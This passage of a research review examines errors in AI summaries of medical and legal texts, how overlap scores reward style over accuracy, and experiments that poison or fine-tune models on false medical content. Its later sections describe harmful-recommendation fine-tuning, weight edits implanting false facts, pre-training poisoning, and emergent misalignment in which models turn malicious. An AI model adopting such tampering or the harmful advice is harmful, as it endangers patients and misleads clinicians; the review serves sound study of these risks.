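| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
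| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of something tend to think of it. Using a setting that makes the output less random reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

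Specialists' summaries from the medical digest *NEJM Journal Watch* provided a human comparison for the full articles. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the three models in this comparison as for the specialists.

The 71% figure is not the share of dangerous summaries, because it includes harmless changes of tense as well as serious errors like the one about dulaglutide. Peters and Chin-Yee do not report how many there were of each, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. If a study found that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats and the summary reads "does not significantly increase" them, that counts as an overgeneralisation, though it would mislead few readers.

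All ten models are also out of date, but newer ones still have related problems. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by having them summarise 200 clinical trials separately for healthcare providers, patients and the organisations that pay for care. All three models failed mainly by making claims that the source didn't support. Unsupported claims are a wider category than overgeneralisation, so these results don't show whether overgeneralisation has become more or less common.

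Sometimes the exaggeration is already in the source. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Usually the researchers had described an unfavourable result in optimistic terms, such as "encouraging". In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of academic papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A summary that accurately reflects an abstract can therefore still overstate the research.

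### Omission and invention in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran the largest sentence-by-sentence study of AI clinical notes, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tried 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps on 25 consultations each, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors compared the notes with the transcripts, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The study counted an error as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

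The doctors found unsupported content in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%). This content included invented and altered facts, and 30% of the cases were negations, such as recording a symptom as absent when the patient had it. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes left out 1,712 (3.45%) that the doctors thought should have been covered.

These percentages look reassuringly small, but they have different bases, and a note contains many sentences. It is more useful to count errors per note:

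| | All errors | Per note | Major errors | Per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or altered | 191 | 0.4 | 84 | 0.2 |
| Omitted | 1,712 | 3.8 | 286 | 0.6 |

On average, there was one major invention or alteration for every five notes and one major omission for every one or two notes. An invention was more likely to be major than an omission (44% compared with 17%), but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors.

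The averages also hide large differences between set-ups. One change of prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major inventions from four to one. Results were much worse when the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, with 47 major omissions and 25 major inventions.

Fox and colleagues point out that Asgari's team is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of product. Fox's team audited 565 notes from recorded and scripted consultations, none with real patients. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each reported error. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Clinicians who checked small samples agreed with nearly all of these findings.

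Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier ones. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers counted errors. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they rechecked contained an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, mentions published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

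Physicians were more positive about AI notes of their own consultations. In a pilot by Taylor et al. (2026), they judged 94.7% of 356 notes free from significant errors, although a few contained errors that could have caused serious harm.

Human-written notes also contain many errors. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates of at least one error and four omissions per note, which is no better than their own AI results, but those estimates come from other studies that used different methods. The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a direct comparison in which clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes, and thoroughness was one of the scribes' main weaknesses.

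These studies give no comparable rates for legal summaries. *TriBench-Ko* comes closest, but it measures whether models can recognise a faulty statement, not how often they write one. It tested 13 models on ready-made summaries and other legal texts, some with deliberate errors. The best overall model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.93 out of 1 on items with invented content but only 0.53 on items with omissions, little better than guessing.

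### Accident and intent

A summary can mislead in any of these five ways without anyone intending it. The AI scribes produced notes with invented, altered and missing facts even though their developers wanted accurate notes, and the chatbots overgeneralised when someone asked only for a summary.

Even slanted selection can be accidental. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) copied the care records of 617 older people in London, changing each person's gender in the copy, and had four models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma used more words about physical and mental health for men than for women with otherwise identical records. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Both descriptions are true, and the slant is visible only when they are compared, but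 a care manager would normally see just one.

Rickman found that Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions, not inventing conditions for men. The eight-billion-weight Llama 3, the same size that the Munich team adapted, showed no significant gender differences. Nobody in this study fine-tuned either model, so it is unclear whether an adapter trained on biased records would introduce the problem.

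Given a plain request, Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 medical abstracts and narrowed those of only two, so errors that consistently lean one way are poor evidence of intent to mislead. Intent is also hard to judge in human writing. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* notes that it isn't always easy to distinguish a balanced presentation of trial results from an attempt to mislead.

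Someone who misleads on purpose can control the error. The scribes' mistakes about allergies went both ways, with some notes omitting real allergies and at least one listing a false one. Some mistakes were also obvious, such as a patient's name being changed to "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Someone promoting the stroke drug would want every summary to omit the bleeding and get everything else right.

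The most effective way to mislead depends on the source. An invented citation can support any conclusion, but a reader or a program can look it up. Slanted selection contains no false statement to find, but it requires suitable facts. The stroke trial has such facts, because the drug halved strokes. If a trial found no overall benefit, a deceiver could emphasise a minor outcome that happened to improve, as some human authors do. If nothing improved, they would have to alter or invent a result.

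## What honest adaptation does to legal and medical summaries

Most people who train a legal or medical adapter want better summaries, and by the usual measures they get them. The adapted model's summaries look more like those lawyers and doctors write. But their accuracy doesn't reliably improve, and in some studies it fell.

### How researchers score summaries

Researchers usually compare a model's summary with a reference summary, which a person has written for the same document. The most common score, ROUGE, counts the words that the two have in common. If the summary has m words, the reference has n words and they share s of them, then:

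- precision = s / m
- recall = s / n
- F1 = 2s / (m + n)

F1 balances precision and recall, and papers usually report it as the main figure. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

BERTScore allows for different wording. A language model turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. A program then matches every token with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities. "Drug" and "medicine" count as close, whereas ROUGE treats them as unrelated.

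ROUGE and BERTScore measure how similar a summary is to the reference. FActScore measures accuracy by using a language model to split the summary into separate claims and check each one against a source. The score is the share of claims the source supports. A summary with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95%, regardless of what it leaves out.

Likeness and accuracy can come apart completely. Suppose the reference summary of the invented stroke trial is "The drug reduced strokes but increased severe bleeding." Two other summaries would get these scores out of 100:

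| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug increased strokes but reduced severe bleeding." | 100 | 43 | 75 | 0 |
| "Patients on the medicine had fewer strokes and more serious haemorrhages." | 21 | 0 | 21 | 100 |

The false summary gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it contains the same eight words as the reference. The true summary shares only "the" and "strokes" with the reference.

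### The Munich adapters

Afzal and colleagues tested the most promising of their 84 Llama 3 adapters on 100 new documents per field. The medical documents were research articles from the *BMJ*, with their abstracts as reference summaries, and the legal ones were Indian and British court cases.

The table shows the adapter with the highest ROUGE score in each field. "ROUGE" here is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

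| Field | Model | ROUGE | BERTScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Llama 3 8B | 25.75 | 84.88 | 95.86 |
| Medicine | Llama 3 70B | 25.27 | 84.78 | 96.36 |
| Medicine | Llama 3 8B with adapter | 28.56 | 86.06 | 94.17 |
| Law | Llama 3 8B | 23.60 | 85.22 | 92.55 |
| Law | Llama 3 70B | 21.58 | 84.69 | 91.23 |
| Law | Llama 3 8B with adapter | 24.11 | 85.26 | 91.66 |

In both fields, the adapted model beat the original and the much larger 70-billion-weight model on likeness, but its FActScore fell below the original's. The share of unsupported claims rose from 4.1% to 5.8% in medicine and from 7.5% to 8.3% in law. The same happened with scientific papers and news. Of the four fields, news had the largest gain in ROUGE and the largest fall in FActScore, from 97.7% to 89.1%, while law had the smallest of each.

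The legal differences are too small to mean much in a sample of 100 documents. The medical result also depends on the adapter. A LoRA trained on PubMed articles raised ROUGE to 27.50 and left FActScore almost unchanged at 95.65%, so summaries can become more similar to the reference summaries without becoming less accurate.

The legal adapter seems to have learned the form of its training examples, which were summaries of American civil rights lawsuits, more than a general skill at summarising law. It raised average ROUGE from 24.0 to 30.3 on other lawsuits from the same collection, but by only half a point on Indian and British cases. The medical adapter, trained on articles about COVID-19, improved by about three points both on similar articles and on those from the *BMJ*. Medical papers follow much the same conventions across journals, but American and Indian lawsuit summaries can look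 very different.

The test had two other weaknesses. The team capped summaries at 256 tokens, although the legal references averaged 906, so even a perfect summary could reach a ROUGE-1 score of only about 44. The team also wanted documents newer than Llama 3, so that the model could not have seen them in training, but the legal cases it used come from a collection that other researchers described in 2022.

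### What the Munich experts compared

Two specialists in each field compared summaries of 25 documents. Some comparisons were between the original model and adapters from other fields, such as a combination of medical and news adapters applied to a court case. The specialists preferred the adapted summary in only 18% of these medical comparisons and 10% of the legal ones. This is unsurprising, because the best of these adapters had also scored below the original model on both ROUGE and FActScore.

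In the remaining comparisons, the specialists rated adapters from other fields as equal to or better than adapters from the same field in 40% of medical cases and 64% of legal cases.

The experts never compared a same-field adapter with the original model, so the study doesn't show whether they would prefer the summaries that scored best. The legal results suggest they would not. The legal specialists rarely chose an adapter borrowed from another field over the original model, yet 64% of the time they found it at least as good as a legal one. If their preferences were consistent, they would probably have preferred the original model to the legal adapter too. However, the 64% includes ties, and the sample is small.

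### Supreme Court summaries

The clearest evidence from law concerns the US Supreme Court, which publishes an official summary, or syllabus, with each opinion. A lawyer employed by the Court writes the syllabus and the Justices approve it. In *CaseSumm*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 5,455 opinions and their syllabuses. One training run took about two hours on seven A100 chips. The same number of chip-hours would cost less than $50 even at the autumn 2026 median price for the faster H100.

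They then had three models summarise 622 other opinions and compared the results with the syllabuses:

| Model | Average words | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 126 | 64.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B with adapter | 447 | 63.3 | 43.1 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 71.2 | 37.1 | 45.1 | 64.6 |

The adapter more than doubled Mistral's ROUGE-1 score and put it ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, a far larger model. Much of this gain came from length. The syllabuses averaged 750 words, so a 126-word summary could hardly have contained more than 17% of their words. With the adapter, Mistral wrote longer summaries, which raised recall, but precision fell slightly. The 28-point rise in ROUGE is therefore a poor measure of how much better the model became at summarising law.

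Heddaya and colleagues also asked second- and third-year law students to read opinions, rank five summaries of each on completeness, relevance, clarity and legal style, and count the false statements. The students didn't know who or what had written the summaries. One was the official syllabus, one was by GPT-4 Turbo, one was by the adapted Mistral, and two more were by human writers, from the commercial service Westlaw and the public website Oyez.

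The adapted Mistral matched the official syllabuses on everything except factual accuracy. About 20% of its summaries contained at least one factual error, while GPT-4 Turbo was about as accurate as the syllabuses. Overall, the students most often preferred GPT-4 Turbo, especially for clarity.

Two of the adapted model's errors show how serious they could be:

- **A reversed ruling.** In a Texas death penalty case, the summary stated that the District Court had ruled for the prisoner and found the state's death penalty scheme unconstitutional. The court had actually rejected every one of his arguments.
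- **A garbled authority.** The summary of another case cited "Sherbert v. Velelline" and gave the wrong volume and page. The real case is Sherbert v. Verner.

The citation has the right format and half of the right name. A lawyer who looked it up would quickly find the mistake, but the death penalty error is harder to catch without reading the opinion. GPT-4 Turbo's errors were subtler. In a case about the American flag, it wrote that the Court rejected the state's interest in protecting the flag as a symbol. The Court actually assumed this interest was valid and ruled against the state for another reason.

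The human evidence is thin. The students did 57 readings of 33 cases and found only ten errors in the adapted model's summaries. With a sample this small, "matched" means any difference was probably smaller than about half a place in the ranking. The students also never saw summaries from the original Mistral, which Heddaya and colleagues left out because of its poor automatic scores. The study therefore shows that an adapted model can combine an official style with frequent errors, but not whether the adapter made errors more common.

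### Where automatic scores and readers disagree

Heddaya and colleagues used correlation to check how closely the automatic rankings matched the students'. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the opposite order.

| Score | Completeness | Legal style | Clarity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
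| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Summaries with higher scores tended to seem more complete and sound more like a lawyer's work, but they also tended to contain more irrelevant material. The scores were almost unrelated to clarity. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the students' somewhat better than the scores did on clarity but less well on completeness, so they were no better overall.

These correlations don't cover factual errors. This omission matters to developers because ROUGE and BERTScore are often the only results available. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026), for example, reports that LoRA consistently outperformed full fine-tuning on medical texts, but leaves evaluation by clinical experts to future work.

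### Evidence from other courts and clinics

Summaries of Indian judgments show a similar split. *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (Datta, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4 with Gemma 2, a model with only two billion weights, adapted using LoRA. The adapted model scored 28.2 on ROUGE-2 and GPT-4 scored 21.2. But only 47% of the names of people, places and organisations in the adapted model's summaries also appeared in the judgment, compared with 76% for GPT-4. The gap is wide, although the software that picks out names makes mistakes and GPT-4 summarised only 50 of the 468 test judgments.

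A law graduate with two years of professional experience then rated the adapted model's English summaries of ten judgments. The summaries scored 5 out of 5 for fluency, 3.5 for factual consistency and 3 for coverage of the important information. They usually reported the final ruling correctly but scored only 2 on the parties' arguments. One reader and ten judgments are too few to establish a rate, but the scores fit the pattern in the Supreme Court study.

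In *CourtPressGER*, Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Teuken 7B to turn rulings by Germany's highest courts into press releases. Training made its output more similar to the reference releases, raising its ROUGE-1 score from 16.3 to 28.7 and its BERTScore from 66 to 80. But an AI judge's rating of its factual accuracy barely moved, from 3.06 to 3.08 out of 10. Three human annotators ranked 11 versions of each press release, and the model's average rank went from 10.4 to 10.2. A newer version of Teuken started with higher scores, and training changed both its similarity and its accuracy very little.

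Nagl and colleagues don't mention adapters, so they may have changed all of the model's weights. They also point out that an earlier Swiss study was more favourable, finding that small fine-tuned models could come close to large ones on technical case summaries. A press release for the public may be harder for a model to learn to write than a lawyer's headnote, which often repeats the wording of the judgment.

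In one medical example, even the form hardly improved. Rodrigues and Lopes (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, used QLoRA to train Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on records of about 20,000 hospital stays. Each run took almost four days on a single gaming graphics card. Mistral's scores barely improved, and most of Llama 2's got worse, even though it had become much better at predicting the training text. A developer therefore can't assume that cheap training has produced a convincing specialist model, even when the run succeeds.

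Most of these models are now old. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and the Munich team's Llama 3 from 2024. The most useful evidence on newer models comes from veterinary medicine. In *PetQA*, Kim, Ham and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 14 models, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on about 6,000 of vets' answers to pet owners. ROUGE and BERTScore rose for all 14 models. But factuality fell for 11 of them when an AI judge compared the facts in each answer with those in the vet's, and helpfulness ratings fell for all 14.

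Kim and colleagues read 100 answers from one fine-tuned model and found them shorter, more generic and more cautious than its answers before fine-tuning. Part of the fall in factuality may therefore come from missing facts rather than false ones. The study also tested question answering, where the model has to rely on its own knowledge. Accuracy should be easier in summarisation, because the model is given the source document.

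Newer models also have accuracy problems without any adaptation. *Gavel* (2026), a test of 12 leading models on legal cases, found that the models left out key facts more often than they made facts up. An adapter built on a current model might start from a better baseline than Mistral 7B, but it would still have that weakness.

### Why form improves first

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of a reference summary, and many of those tokens depend on conventions that are the same in every document. For example, nearly all modern Supreme Court syllabuses set out the facts and then introduce the Court's conclusions with the word "Held". A model trained on thousands of examples of that pattern can apply it to any new case. But it has to find facts specific to a case, such as whether the court ruled for the prisoner, in the source each time, and a few thousand examples may do little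 to make it better at finding them.

The small amount of training needed supports this explanation. In *AdaptEval*, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 1,000 medical articles raised its average ROUGE score from 10.9 to 25.8, and using 10,000 articles raised it only one point further. When the researchers compared the words that the fine-tuned and original models were likely to choose, most differences were stylistic, though they compared only ten samples.

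A summary can resemble the reference and still not look right to an expert. Two specialists in the *AdaptEval* study ranked summaries of 25 scientific papers by how well their vocabulary and style suited the field. They ranked the fine-tuned Llama 2 first only 12% of the time and generally preferred models given two examples in the prompt. The law students in the Supreme Court study were more impressed by the adapted model they evaluated. An adapter can therefore produce a convincing professional style, but doesn't always.

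Reference summaries can also teach a model to go beyond its source. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays with the notes staff wrote earlier in each stay. An AI checker found support in the notes for only 18.8% of the facts in the summaries. The other facts were not necessarily wrong, since a doctor may have changed a prescription on the last day or learned something by talking to the patient.

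A model that receives only the notes has no access to this information, but training on such summaries rewards it for writing it anyway, most easily by producing details that sound typical of a discharge summary. Dua and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so this is an inference. It could help explain the poor results of Rodrigues and Lopes, who used records from the same hospital database. In their training data, the average discharge summary (1,803 words) was longer than the notes behind it (1,553 words).

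The choice of score can hide the problem. For both models that Dua and colleagues tested, ROUGE-L tracked agreement with the doctor more closely on facts missing from the notes than on facts the notes supported. A developer who selects the adapter with the highest ROUGE-L could therefore get the one whose unsupported statements most often match the doctor's.

### Training for accuracy

Developers can change what the training rewards. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to prefer the more factually consistent of two summaries. On BBC news articles, all four models tested scored higher for consistency and lower on ROUGE-L than they did after ordinary fine-tuning. For the Llama model, consistency rose from 86.1 to 88.7 and ROUGE-L fell from 19.2 to 18.3. A developer choosing by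 ROUGE-L alone would have rejected the more consistent version of all four models.

Extra training on legal documents can also help. Datta and colleagues trained some of their models on 27,000 Indian legal documents before teaching them to summarise. For a model called T5, this raised the share of names in the summaries that also appeared in the judgment from 65% to 84%. Without the extra training, T5 had sometimes invented institutions such as a "Supreme Court of Bombay". Gemma 2's share rose only from 47% to 48%, although the legal expert's rating of its factual consistency rose from 3.5 to 4.

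Developers can also have a separate program check accuracy. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) combines a fact-checker with a LoRA adapter trained on more than 40,000 patient records. All of these measures take extra work, and a developer who looks only at ROUGE has little reason to do it.

The result matters because readers can normally treat professional style as a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that the content is sound. A person who can write like a Supreme Court lawyer has usually spent years studying law, but a model can pick up much of that style in two hours of training without becoming equally reliable. The model that wrote the false account of the Texas ruling had a style that law students ranked level with the Court's own.

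## What happens when a model is trained on false medical or legal content

Several research teams have trained models on false or harmful answers to see what changes. Most of these experiments concern advice, usually medical. The few that trained models to write false summaries used news articles.

### Harmful medical recommendations

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained commercial and open-weight models to give harmful recommendations about real patients. They used 1,200 discharge notes from a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The notes were too long for some of the models, so the researchers had GPT-4 shorten them from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. The researchers used 1,000 of the shortened notes for training and 200 for testing.

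Each model had three tasks for every patient:

- decide whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine
- give a short diagnosis and suggest drugs
- list the tests needed for a diagnosis

For each task, the team prepared a normal answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, combined ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), or called for unnecessary scans. The team trained some copies of each model on the normal answers and others on the harmful ones. It fine-tuned the open-weight models with QLoRA adapters and the OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud service.

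The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model recommended the vaccine or the dangerous combination:

| Model | Vaccine: original | Vaccine: normal training | Vaccine: harmful training | Drugs: original | Drugs: normal training | Drugs: harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 99.5 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 77.1 |
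| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5 | 100.0 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.0 | 86.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 80.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26.4 | 93.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 80.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94.0 | 95.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 91.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 35.3 | 91.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 85.1 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.0 | 88.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 74.1 |

GPT-4o changed the least, but the share of patients for whom it recommended the vaccine still fell from 88.1% to 20.4%, and the share for whom it recommended the dangerous combination rose from 1.0% to 60.2%. Llama 2 7B, the closest in size to the model the Munich team adapted, was among the models that changed the most. With only 200 test patients, individual percentages could be off by six or seven points, which is far too little to affect the overall result.

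The original models are a poor baseline for the vaccine task because their rates of recommending the vaccine ranged from 8% to 100% for the same patients. Llama 2 70B's rate seems to have changed very little after training on false answers, from 8.0% to 2.5%. But the copy trained on normal answers recommended the vaccine to 86.6% of patients, so the content of the training data made a difference of 84 points.

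Recommendations for scans rose less, because the models already recommended them often. GPT-4o's rates for ultrasound, CT, X-ray and MRI rose from between 30% and 64% to between 92% and 98% after harmful training. Some of the manipulated answers would have been dangerous given the patient's condition. Yang and colleagues found that the models recommended ibuprofen to people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

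The changes also carried over to 200 patient summaries from published case reports, a different kind of text from the hospital notes. Written instructions alone shifted most of the models by a similar amount. The team's attempts to detect or undo the harmful training had mixed success.

Harmful recommendations became much more common as the share of harmful examples in the training data increased. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were harmful. This makes it harder to corrupt a hospital's adapter by slipping a few false examples into its records, but it doesn't hinder someone who controls the whole dataset.

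### Exam scores after harmful training

Yang and colleagues then gave the GPT-4o copies three standard sets of medical questions. Each cell below shows the percentage correct after normal training, followed by the percentage correct after harmful training.

| Training task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9 → 78.9 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 64.3 → 62.3 |
| Drugs | 80.8 → 80.2 | 73.1 → 71.7 | 67.7 → 61.2 |
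| Tests | 80.2 → 81.5 | 72.4 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 64.3 |

On average, harmful training lowered the scores by only 1.4 points, and the copies trained to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than their normally trained counterparts. The two largest falls, 6.5 points for drugs on PubMedQA and 3.7 for the vaccine on MedMCQA, are bigger than chance would usually produce, so the training may have done some general damage. A hospital would have trouble noticing it, though, because it would receive one model with plausible exam scores and no normally trained counterpart to compare it with.

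Good exam results are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an adapter. The exams test general medical knowledge, and this training changed the model's behavior in three specific situations.

### How far a recommendation is from a summary

The fine-tuned models in this experiment used summaries only as input and wrote recommendations with justifications. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, which were not meant to mislead, and no model was trained to misrepresent a patient's note.

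The task was also simpler than writing a false summary. The harmful recommendation was the same for every patient, whether it was to avoid the vaccine, add the two drugs or order the scans. To write a misleading summary of a stroke trial, a model would have to find the result for severe bleeding, change it or leave it out, and still report the number of patients and the length of the trial correctly. The result it had to hide would differ from trial to trial. The models in this study did have to adapt their justifications, such as by explaining how a vaccine might worsen a particular patient's illness, but the percentages measure only what they recommended.

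A model can describe its source accurately and still make a harmful recommendation. For example, it might correctly report a patient's kidney disease and then suggest a drug that makes it worse. Yang and colleagues measured harmful recommendations but did not score whether the justifications misstated the notes. They describe the justifications as plausible and hard for non-experts to fault, but report no test of this with readers.

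The study is still the best evidence that a cheap adapter can produce a chosen medical falsehood. It used about as many examples as the Munich team used for each honest adapter, and training Llama 2 7B took only one GPU. A language model wrote the harmful answers, so the team didn't have to pay specialists to prepare training data. Summaries of medical research often end with a recommendation, which the same training could probably change. It is unclear whether it could also falsify the findings that come before the recommendation.

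### Implanting individual facts

In an earlier study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) altered about 1.1% of a model's weights to implant one false biomedical statement at a time. After one such change, the open-weight model GPT-J described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

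The team tested 1,025 false statements. On average, the model became less likely to complete a sentence with the correct fact and much more likely to complete it with the false one, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. The model's free writing about the subject also moved closer to the false statement. Its general ability to predict text stayed the same.

Han and colleagues also edited Llama 3 8B, using 1,048 false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model's answer differed from the original model's 36% of the time. Some of the original answers may already have been wrong, so this isn't quite an error rate.

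Each edit adds a rank-one matrix, as the smallest possible LoRA adapter would. But Han and colleagues calculated each edit for one specific fact instead of training on a large set of examples. In their comparison, direct editing implanted facts more reliably than fine-tuning and affected unrelated answers less.

These tests relied on facts stored in the model's weights, without a source document. A summariser that has learned a false maximum dose might still copy the correct one from a patient's note. The edit would matter more if the source omitted something and the model filled it in from memory.

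Such edits may also have become less effective. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated an attack that edits a model's weights so that it mislabels texts containing a secret word. The attack had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2. In six tests on three newer open-weight models with one to four billion weights, its success rate ranged from 0% to 40% and was at or near zero in three. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect of changing one or two layers fades as the signal passes through a deeper network.

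This is only indirect evidence about medical facts. The test concerned labels for news stories and the sentiment of short texts, and some of the models could barely do the task. The three-billion-parameter Llama got the sentiment right about half the time, as guessing would. Han and colleagues had also reported success with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is larger than any model in the newer comparison.

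False medical content can also enter during pre-training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a large training collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on standard tests. False vaccine articles making up one million of 100 billion tokens raised harmful content by 4.8%, the researchers report in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. This effect is much smaller than those Yang and colleagues achieved, and the method is less practical. The false pages have to be online when a developer collects its data, according to NYU Langone, where the research team works. Whoever planted them then has to wait for that developer to train a model and has little control over what it learns.

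### When bad advice affects other subjects

Training on harmful answers can have much wider effects than the trainer intended. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, because the model departed from what its developers wanted in ways the training examples never showed.

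Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with medical advice. Their training data consists of 7,049 harmful answers to health questions, with a matching set of good answers as a control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes and reuses this data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in models as small as half a billion weights, and even a rank-one LoRA on a single matrix could cause it. Such an adapter on one of the query matrices in the Munich team's Llama 3 would have 8,192 weights and take up about 16 kilobytes.

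Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately and gave the models 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

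Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong ones. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. Models trained on subtle errors were also less likely to recommend something illegal. They are more relevant to false summaries, which have to avoid absurdity to be convincing.

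When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of correct and subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong, compared with three-quarters for code. A developer who carelessly trains on unreliable medical advice could therefore cause misalignment by accident. In their tests, ordinary human-written data led to broad misalignment only when the trained model also became slightly incoherent or the original model had already shown mild problems.

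### Why the harm spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that separates a model's internal signals into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the features before and after harmful training and identified ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The most powerful, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the harmfully trained models.

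One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Imitating a malicious or sarcastic character helps it predict harmful advice, so fine-tuning on such advice makes that character more prominent, including in answers about money, politics or power. Subtly wrong training data tended to activate a different feature, connected with understatement, which may explain why models trained on it sounded less absurd.

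The medical-advice researchers later tried to confine the harm to medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data reduced both problems. By the time the general misalignment had disappeared, the model was giving bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

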